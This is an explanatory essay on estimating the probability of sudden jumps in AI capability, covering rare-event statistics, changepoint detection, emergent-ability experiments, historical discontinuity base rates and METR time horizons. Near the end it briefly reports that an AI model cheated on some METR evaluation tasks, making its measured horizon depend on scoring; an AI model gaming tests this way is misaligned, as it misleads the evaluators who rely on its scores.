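Suppose a researcher has a list of 40 past jumps in various technologies, sorted by cause, and 12 of them have a cause that appears nowhere else on the list. The chance that the next jump will have a new cause is then about 12/40, or 30%.

To see why this works, suppose the order of the jumps carries no information, so that each of the 40 was equally likely to have come last. The last jump would have been a surprise only if its cause appeared nowhere else on the list. Twelve of the 40 jumps had such a cause, so there was about a 30% chance that the last jump would be a surprise, and the chance for the next one should be nearly the same.

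*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania's linguistics department, tests the Good–Turing method on artificial data. A computer picked 100 whole numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, and repeated this five times. Between 84 and 96 of the numbers in each batch appeared only once, so the method's estimates of the chance that the next number would be new ranged from 84% to 96%. The true chance was between 90% and 91% every time.

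According to the same page, the method can fail when animals travel in herds. A naturalist who sees 30 antelope in a row has met one herd, so she has less evidence than 30 separate sightings would give her. Advances in AI can also cluster, since one new training method may produce jumps on several benchmarks at once.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher sorts the cases. If she decides that the 12 one-off causes are six causes that occurred twice each, no cause appears exactly once and her estimate falls from 30% to zero. If she splits the other causes more finely, the estimate rises. Biologists have fairly settled rules for telling one species from another, but nobody has such rules for the causes of technological jumps.

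A philosophical puzzle remains about how anyone can assign a probability to something she has never thought of. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), described such an event as an outcome "for which no slot has been provided". In his example, a naturalist in unfamiliar country expects to see black crows but has never considered meeting a giant panda, so she can't have given that a probability in advance.

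Zabell's answer, which uses the mathematics of John Kingman, is that an observer can assign probabilities to patterns of repetition without naming any species. Before setting out, she can give a probability that the first and fourth animals she sees will be of the same species and that the second and third will be of two other species. If she thinks the order of the sightings carries no information, she should give the same probability to any two patterns with groups of the same sizes.

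This condition alone allows many sets of beliefs. The simplest standard one corresponds to drawing balls from an urn that starts with a single black ball. Whenever someone draws the black ball, she puts it back with a ball of a brand-new colour. Whenever she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. The black ball has a weight θ (theta), which sets how likely she is to draw it compared with any one coloured ball. After N draws:

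chance of a new colour on the next draw = θ ÷ (N + θ)

When θ is 1, the formula matches a rule that the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. After 40 jumps, it gives a 1/41 chance, or 2.4%, that the next cause will be new, far below the Good–Turing figure. But a forecaster can instead fit θ to the data. If the 40 jumps had 20 different causes, the best-fitting value is about 15, and the chance of a new cause rises to about 28%.

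Both methods estimate the chance of something new, but neither divides the 30% among particular new causes, so the naturalist could not have used them to predict a panda. They also give a chance per jump, not per year. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a jump by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that the next jump will have a new cause, should give a 3% chance that the next jump will arrive by then and have a new cause.

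### Giving special causes a rate

The Good–Turing method assumes that the order of cases doesn't matter, but a special cause changes a process at a particular time. Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics for detecting such changes quickly. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) explains that its methods have to balance quick detection against false alarms, much as Shewhart's limits do.

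In the early 1960s the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best procedure for a process in which the change, if it hasn't yet come, has the same chance of coming in each period. It updates the probability that the change has already happened:

1. Before each reading, the observer raises the probability slightly, because the change may have come since the last one.
2. She multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the reading is after the change than before it.
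3. She raises an alarm if the resulting probability is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a special cause has a 2% chance of arriving each month, and a certain signal is 20 times as likely after the cause arrives as before. A signal in the first month raises the probability that the cause has arrived from 2% to 29%. By the next reading, the probability has risen to 30% because the cause could have arrived in the meantime, and a second signal raises it to 90%. If the second reading had instead been half as likely after the cause arrived as before, the probability would have fallen to 18%.

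After one signal, the probability of a special cause still depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 10% rises to 69%, a prior of 2% rises to 29%, and a prior of zero stays at zero. This counts against the encyclopaedia article's zero-prior argument, because if an engineer gave special causes a prior of zero, no point on a control chart could make her suspect one. Anyone who looks for a cause is giving some probability to there being one, even if she has no idea what it is.

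Quality-control researchers soon began to assign a rate of occurrence to special causes. In *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (1952), Girshick and Rubin described a production process that is always in one of four states, two of them states of repair, with known probabilities of moving between them. They worked out which inspection rules would earn the most. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan did something similar for Shewhart's control charts, showing how to choose the sample size, the time between samples and the control limits to earn roughly the highest average net income.

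In Duncan's model, as Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) describe it, an assignable cause occurs at a rate λ (lambda), so the average time until it occurs is 1/λ. If λ is 0.02 an hour, that average is 50 hours, and the cause has a 15% chance of occurring during an eight-hour shift.

A simplified version of Duncan's problem shows how the fault rate helps determine how often to sample. Suppose each sample costs $4, a fault costs $100 for every hour it goes unnoticed, and a sample always reveals it. If the manager samples every h hours, sampling costs 4/h dollars an hour. A fault goes unnoticed for h/2 hours on average, so at a rate of 0.02 faults an hour, faults cost about 0.02 × 100 × h/2, or h dollars an hour. The total is lowest, at $4 an hour, when she samples every two hours.

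Now suppose she wrongly believes that the fault occurs only once in 200 hours. She will sample every four hours and pay $5 an hour. Her estimate of the rate is off by a factor of four, but it raises her costs by only a quarter. A prior can be badly wrong and still be much more useful than no prior, provided that mistakes do little harm and she can correct them later.

The model usually assumes that the risk is the same in every hour, however long the machine has been running. This assumption suits power surges better than tools that wear out. *Exact economic design of nX charts for general time in-control distributions* extends the method to several other patterns of risk over time. According to *Effect of process failure mechanisms on economic X control charts* (1994), the choice of pattern affects how a chart should be designed, especially when the shift to be detected is small.

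### Doing without a rate

Other statisticians designed procedures that need no probability for the change. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that Page meant it to avoid the information loss in Shewhart's chart, which compares one observation at a time with a limit.

The manager of the fuse factory could use CUSUM to check whether the failure rate has risen from 4% to 6%. Each week she works out how many times more likely the number of failures is at 6% than at 4%, and takes the logarithm. The result is positive if 20 or more of the 400 fuses fail, and negative otherwise. She adds it to a running total, which she resets to zero whenever it falls below zero.

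A week with 24 failures adds 1.8 to the total, so after three such weeks the total is 5.4. If she has set her alarm at 5, she now looks for a cause, although 24 is well inside the limits of her control chart. She does this without having said how likely the failure rate was to rise. With the alarm set at 5, false alarms are at least 148 weeks apart on average.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, credit the American mathematician Gary Lorden with the fundamental minimax theory of such procedures. "Minimax" means making the worst case as mild as possible. Lorden treated the time of the change as fixed but unknown, without assigning it a probability. He looked for the rule that minimizes the longest expected delay for a given average time between false alarms.

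Page's and Lorden's methods are the closest that mathematical statistics comes to treating special causes as Shewhart did, and they work well. But they are only rules for when to raise an alarm. They can't replace a forecast, because they don't give the probability that a change has happened or that one will happen by 2028. CUSUM also requires a description of the process after the change, such as the 6% failure rate.

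The methods with and without a prior are also closely related. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky show that as the rate in Shiryaev's procedure approaches zero, it becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which people use without a prior. An engineer who refuses to name a rate may therefore act much like one who thinks changes are very rare.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecaster can use CUSUM to watch for a change to a 6% failure rate because someone has already thought of that change. If she suspects that her list of possible causes is incomplete, she can add "something not on this list", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. She can give it a prior, perhaps using the Good–Turing estimate, but it is difficult to update that prior when new evidence arrives.

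Suppose she gives the catch-all 5%, and then an AI system gets a benchmark score so high that every cause on her list gave it only a 1% chance. To update, she needs to know how likely the score was if the true cause is something not on the list:

| Chance of the score if the cause is unlisted | Probability of the catch-all after the score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 100% | 84% |

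She has no way to tell which row to use. A listed cause, such as a doubling of computing power, gives her some idea of what scores to expect, but "something else" doesn't. The likelihood of a score under "something else" is an average of its likelihoods under all the causes included there, weighted by how probable each cause is. Suppose there are two such causes, one that would produce the score 90% of the time and another that would produce it 1% of the time. The average could be anything from 1% to 90%, depending on the weights, and she can't assign weights to causes she hasn't thought of.

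The catch-all hypothesis has a definite likelihood for one kind of evidence, the size of the jump, because a five-year jump puts the index at least five years ahead of its trend whatever caused it. But nobody can work out how strongly early signs, such as an odd laboratory result or a sudden wave of hiring, point to a cause that no one has imagined.

Sometimes a forecaster thinks of a new possibility and has to revise her probabilities to include it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). The rule lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities while keeping their ratios to one another the same, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new one. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to no jump by the end of 2028, 6% to a jump from a new training method, and 4% to a jump from more computing power. She then realises that AI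 systems might speed up AI research, and gives 10% to a jump from that cause. Under the rule, the other three fall to 81%, 5.4% and 3.6%.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that even the ratios shouldn't always stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

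The same thing can happen with AI. A forecaster sees a surprisingly high test score and judges that a jump in capability is four times as likely as no jump. Then she realises that the test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would explain the score without a jump. She should now think a jump less likely, so her ratio of four to one should fall.

Steele and Stefánsson's objection seems right, and it means there is no mechanical rule for revising probabilities when a forecaster thinks of a new possibility. She has to reconsider what her earlier evidence showed. This makes revising a forecast a matter of judgment, but it doesn't make her earlier forecast meaningless. Doctors had to revise their diagnoses when they learned of new diseases, but their earlier diagnoses were still better than guesses.

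### When data settle the number

A forecaster can always write down a prior for special causes. She can use Laplace's rule for any event she can name and the urn for kinds she can't name, and Duncan's model includes the rate as a parameter. How informative the resulting number is about the world depends on how far the data can correct a badly chosen prior.

One test is to start from two very different priors and see whether the data bring them together. The table shows the yearly chance of a jump for someone who starts with Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 and for someone who starts with Davidson's 1/300, on three invented records:

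| Record | Starting from 1/2 | Starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| No jumps in 70 years | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 7 jumps in 70 years | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| 700 jumps in 7,000 years | 10.0% | 9.6% |

Even seven jumps in 70 years are not enough, because the second forecaster began with the equivalent of 299 years without a jump. She could have chosen a prior with the same average that evidence would change more easily, by using less than one imaginary success and proportionally fewer imaginary failures. With a tenth as many of each, seven jumps in 70 years would have raised her estimate to 7.1%.

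No technology has a useful record of 7,000 years. A researcher could get that many by pooling 70 years from each of a hundred technologies, and the two forecasters would then nearly agree. But their estimates would apply to the average technology, and they would still need a reason to think that AI is as prone to jumps as the others.

For a jump larger than any AI has had, the probability depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions. The ten-year forecasts above ranged from 0.9% to 40%, depending on the start date and the first-year chance. A forecaster who can justify a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100 can narrow that range to between 0.9% and 8.1%, but she has to justify it with evidence from other technologies or knowledge of how AI systems work.

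## Experiments on whether capability jumps in trained models can be predicted

In experiments, researchers can train the same small model hundreds of times and count how often an ability appears. They can't measure how often a technology jumps in this way, because nobody can rerun its history.

### Smooth averages and sudden scores

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average, in units called nats. If it gives the correct word a 50% probability, the loss on that word is 0.69 nats, and at 90% it is 0.11. Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models, and these formulas often extrapolate well. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 training runs to forecast the loss of a run with 333 times the computing power of the largest one, and the forecast was off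 by about 0.03 nats.

Scores on particular tasks are less regular. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of similar design, later did better than guessing. Extending the flat trend in earlier scores would not have predicted this improvement.

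Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of the 50-step job. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Short tests make the jump look sharper still, because weak models often score exactly zero:

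| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance of a zero score on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | almost 0% |

The formula assumes that steps are independent, which they aren't, but it roughly matched how GPT-3 models did at arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When tested on more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent.

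A forecaster can predict a jump of this kind by extrapolating the accuracy of single steps, but the formula magnifies her errors. If she expects 95% accuracy per step and the actual accuracy is 93%, the model will get 48% of the ten-step answers right instead of the 60% she predicted.

Some jumps remain even when the score can change gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. This probability began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

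In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families and twelve sets of questions. They found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a larger model might raise the right answer from 1% to 10% while raising a wrong answer from 0.5% to 12%. It would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer ten times the probability that the smaller model did. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose closely with computing power for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the other options, the result rose closely with computing power for only 40%.

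### Training the same model hundreds of times

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of scores against size can't show how much the scores depend on luck. A number called the seed determines the random values a model starts with and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one of models that hadn't.

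As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of models scoring above 20%, the researchers' threshold for success, mostly rose gradually. The main exception was between two and three layers, where success suddenly became possible. In a similar counting task, with 250 seeds for each size, no single-layer model could count beyond the lengths it had trained on, however wide it was.

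An invented example shows how gradual odds can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a laboratory trains one model at each of four sizes, from smallest to largest:

| Size | Share of runs that would succeed | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 90% | 23% |

There is also a 3% chance that all four fail. The laboratory will probably see a sudden jump and can't tell beforehand at which size. But if it knows the shares in the second column, it can give each possibility a probability.

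Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's loss on its hardest digit. This loss can change continuously, but the two clusters were still there, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so the researchers took two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced their final layers with random numbers, and trained them again with 80 seeds on news articles mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, the MMLU scores of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters, while the model with 1.5 billion scored roughly at or above the level of guessing with every seed. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because the upper cluster started at 25%, the score for guessing among four options, so the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the required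 format and models that hadn't.

Luck also affects when an ability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

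The researchers also found that the models' attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words a model uses, had settled into a particular pattern. When they copied that pattern into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Their main tests used a single prompt for each ability, so these jumps were very narrow.

Most of what happens in training depends less on chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs at the same five sizes and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy among larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from different seeds, even when every model saw the same data in the same order.

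The frequency reading of probability works well for jumps like these. If 60 of 200 runs succeed, the next run with a new seed has about a 30% chance of success, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even von Mises, who rejected probabilities for single people, could have accepted this figure as the frequency of success in a long series of runs. An ability that appears suddenly and without warning in one run can therefore still have an ordinary probability, so jumps of this kind don't belong in the third domain.

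### Predicting where a jump will come

Counting successes doesn't help much if every existing model fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a method for this case. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, and it lets weaker models succeed. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers finetune models that are still at the level of guessing, and record the loss at which finetuned models start to succeed.
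2. They repeat this with fewer examples. The fewer the examples, the better a model has to be before it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve to these results and extend it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which models should start to succeed without finetuning.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. Using versions of the model with 3 billion parameters, they predicted where the models with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point. The researchers then left out the later versions to see how early they could have made a successful prediction:

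| Test | Computing power needed for success, compared with the largest used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, the best of these results would give about a year's warning.

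Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS test. The researchers predicted that models trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. So a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats, which they counted as a success on the other tests, can be far off in the model size it predicts.

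Two years later, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) predicted much further ahead by giving weak models part of the solution to each problem. Without hints, all but the largest models in the Delphi series scored close to zero on GSM8K. When the models could see half the words of a worked solution, all but the smallest scored above 7%. Longer hints raised scores in much the same way as larger models did, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and use it to predict a large model's score without a hint.

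In their best-known result, the hint came from a stronger model that influenced the choice of each word. They forecast the score of a Delphi model with 1,000 times the computing power of any model used to fit the formula. The Delphi model got 25.9% of the problems right, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across the model families and tests they examined, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

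Chance differences between seeds also affected the Delphi forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several seeds for most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one. A forecaster who sees one small model of each size may therefore be extending a trend that is partly noise.

The method needs an existing test with a worked solution to each problem. Of the five model families, only Delphi was built with a single recipe to study scaling. The large models already existed, so the researchers were reproducing known scores, which is easier than forecasting unknown ones.

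In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did make forecasts before the results existed. Howe predicted when small models would learn induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Models learn it after forming a simpler component that looks back one word. In 30 models with identical settings, induction appeared a median of 975 training steps after that component, or about 15% of the way through training. Howe used half of these models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within it in all 15 of the others. Howe then published the rule and trained new models to test it. The interval was right for 10 out of 10 models with a wider design, and for 9 out of 10 that learned a different artificial language. The target was 90%, so these forecasts were well calibrated.

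Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a language where looking back one word was useful in itself, the rule raised a false alarm on all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's output, raised no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the wait after the first sign. Howe then replaced the fixed wait with a proportional one, and the new rule was right for all five models at another learning rate.

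Like a control chart, Howe's method can warn of a coming change without a prior for how often such changes happen, but only if someone knows what sign to look for. Howe could repair the rule because earlier researchers had worked out how induction develops. Nobody has a comparable account of what a model needs before it can, for example, run a research project.

### Tests that don't follow a trend

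These successes involve only a few tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or followed no trend.

The pattern for a task could also change with the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same data. The groups used different model designs and different numbers of answer options. A trend that is reliable in one laboratory's models may therefore not hold in another's.

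Sudden breakthroughs were only one of the irregular patterns among the other 61% of abilities. Those abilities may still be predictable, because Lourie and colleagues checked only whether scores followed one simple kind of curve, and more flexible methods can do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend a model's past scores without assuming any particular curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

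Other work from 2026 suggests that forecasts of scores work best when developers keep the training recipe the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes these forecasts as much noisier than forecasts of loss, but notes that simple formulas often work under controlled conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size and design differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that without such controls, two models can have nearly identical losses and very different scores. AI developers often change their data and methods between major models, so forecasters usually have to work without these controls.

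### From small models to the next large one

A company may train its largest model only once, so nobody can count how many of 200 copies would have succeeded. A forecaster can still extend the trend from smaller models. If 10%, 30% and 60% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, she might give the next size an 85% chance. Her estimate depends on a judgment that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones, and Deming said no amount of past data could replace that kind of judgment. Even so, the results from smaller models make her estimate much better supported than a guess.

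She has less evidence to forecast from if the company adopts a new training method. Repeated runs of one method show how its results vary, but not how often researchers find a better method.

A jump can also come without new training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A scaling law couldn't have predicted this, because the model's size, data and computing power hadn't changed.

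Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests of current models can't reliably predict the specific abilities of future ones. Part of that claim is now out of date, since van Adrichem and colleagues predicted scores to within a few points for a known test and a fixed training recipe. But tests of today's models still don't show when a breakthrough in methods will come.

A jump on one test is also much smaller than a jump in AI capability as a whole. Suppose an index averages 100 tests, and models go from 0% to 100% on ten of them each year, at scattered times. The score on each test jumps, but the index rises steadily by 10 points a year. To put the index five years ahead of its trend, models would have to succeed on about 50 extra tests at once. Lucky seeds are very unlikely to produce that, because a model with an independent 20% chance of success on each of 50 tests would usually succeed on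 between 4 and 16 of them. A new training method could raise the model's chances on all 50 together, but retraining old models with new seeds doesn't reveal how often such methods appear.

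## Measured trends: how often technologies and AI have jumped

New methods have transformed technologies for centuries, so history offers some evidence of how often they cause jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last major update 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Jumps in past technologies

The researchers began with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each, they chose one or more measures, such as the weight of cotton a person could gin in a day, favouring those with good historical data. They then judged the shape of the earlier trend and looked for jumps, which they measured in years of progress at the old rate.

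Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more, though some of these jumps may only reflect patchy data. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of a century or more, meaning a clear break with an established trend, and ten events caused all of these robust jumps. Katja Grace, one of the researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that many details might be wrong, but that she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

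The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. But an invention can cause a jump on one measure and not on another. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective. Penicillin did not put the fall in American deaths from syphilis ten years ahead of its trend.

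The study included two AI trends, and neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a system called AlexNet won in 2012, which helped start the deep-learning boom.

How often a trend jumped depended on what it measured:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
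|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as the brightness of lamps | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An index of general AI capability is closest to the third row, because it is meant to measure what developers are working towards. A score on a single test is more like one feature of a product. Six trends are too few to prove that overall performance never jumps by a century of progress, but the pattern suggests that jumps on single tests will be more common than jumps in general AI capability.

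### Turning the list into a base rate

AI Impacts calculated that robust jumps of a century or more of progress occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of one in AI by the end of 2028, two years away, is about 0.2%. It also calculated that 1.4% of new readings were such jumps. AI models have recently set about seven records a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace they would set 14 in two years, and the chance that at least one would be a jump is 1 − 0.986¹⁴, or 18%.

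The two estimates come from the same history but differ by a factor of about ninety. Counting readings makes sense if each new model is a separate chance to discover something. But most new AI models are modest improvements on the last one, and a company that released twice as many wouldn't double its chance of a breakthrough, so the 18% estimate is almost certainly too high.

AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and went looking for large jumps, which also pushes both figures up. It treats its 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%. AI Impacts also examined several trends over fairly short periods, so it may have missed earlier or later jumps, which would make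 its figures too low.

A larger difficulty is that jumping ahead by a given number of years takes a larger gain on a fast trend than on a slow one. The highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting (carried electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new material raised it by about 57 degrees, which put it 140 years ahead. AI capability has recently been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a 100-year jump would be 1,400 points. The best model in September 2026 scored 166. Jumps of a century may be possible only on slow trends. AI Impacts didn't report jumps of less than ten years, so its study gives no base rate for the five-year jump in the example forecast.

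The study offers some evidence on whether one jump makes another more likely. Of the 20 trends with a jump of ten years or more, 14 had at least one more. But of the 12 trends with a robust jump of a century or more, only two had a second. The higher rate may partly reflect poor trend lines, because a line that misses one reading badly will probably miss others too.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

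Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development, an assumption they call "approximate continuity." It matters to them because they want to test safety measures on today's systems and adjust them for slightly better ones. This approach would fail if the next system were vastly more capable.

Their first argument is that large jumps are rare in other technologies. They rely on AI Impacts' list and its judgement that the base rate is low. AI Impacts takes the same view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It finds the arguments that AI will be an exception unconvincing, but doesn't think they can be dismissed.

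Shah and colleagues also explain why jumps should be rare in a field that spends billions of dollars a year. Thousands of researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If a useful system needs all of them solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any of them helps, total progress is the sum of many gains that arrive at different times. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a single insight that transforms the field becomes harder to find.

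Shah and colleagues cite one study that predicted average scores on broad AI benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power, and another that predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point for a model with 20 times the computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few on which a model went straight from guessing to scoring above 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a test of whether it could judge a bet without being misled by the outcome. In both cases, developers had increased computing power about tenfold or more, which they rarely do in one step.

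Finally, Shah and colleagues considered specific reasons why AI might jump in future. They found a threshold effect most compelling, in which a model that becomes slightly better at coherent reasoning can suddenly do many new things. But they argued that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare.

Their approach can cope with sudden improvements that are small and rare enough, and confined to a narrow ability. They admit that a new training technique could cause a jump, and that someone outside the company could find a way to use an existing model that gives all its users new abilities at once.

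Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion, because AI Impacts measured jumps against calendar time, while approximate continuity is a claim about progress relative to inputs. Nuclear weapons came from a huge wartime programme, so they might look much less abrupt if explosive power were plotted against research effort. The historical base rate is better evidence about jumps over calendar time than about jumps relative to inputs. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that automated AI research will cause a large jump over calendar time.

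The assumption is also hard to test because research effort has no agreed unit. A defender can explain almost any surprise by saying that effort had risen. A better test for a planner is whether capability has jumped relative to time.

### METR's time horizons

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

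1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long the successful ones take.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people half an hour and 20% of those that take eight hours. On a logarithmic scale of task length, its success curve crosses 50% at two hours. Two hours is how long a person would take, and the system usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

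METR (2026) estimated how quickly the horizon has been doubling, using both its original tasks and a larger set introduced in January 2026. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks (interval 129 to 211 days) and 131 days on the larger set. Over the whole series, which starts in 2019, it was about 196 days on both. Progress has therefore sped up, but changing the tasks alone made the recent trend look about a quarter faster.

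By 2026 the best systems were too good for these tasks to measure reliably. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

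At one doubling every 131 days, the difference between 11 and 270 hours is about 1.6 years of progress, so a scoring decision could create or hide a jump of that size. A five-year jump would be 14 extra doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. It would raise a 16-hour horizon to more than 120 years of full-time work for one person. No existing test could measure a horizon that long, though people would probably notice the jump in other ways.

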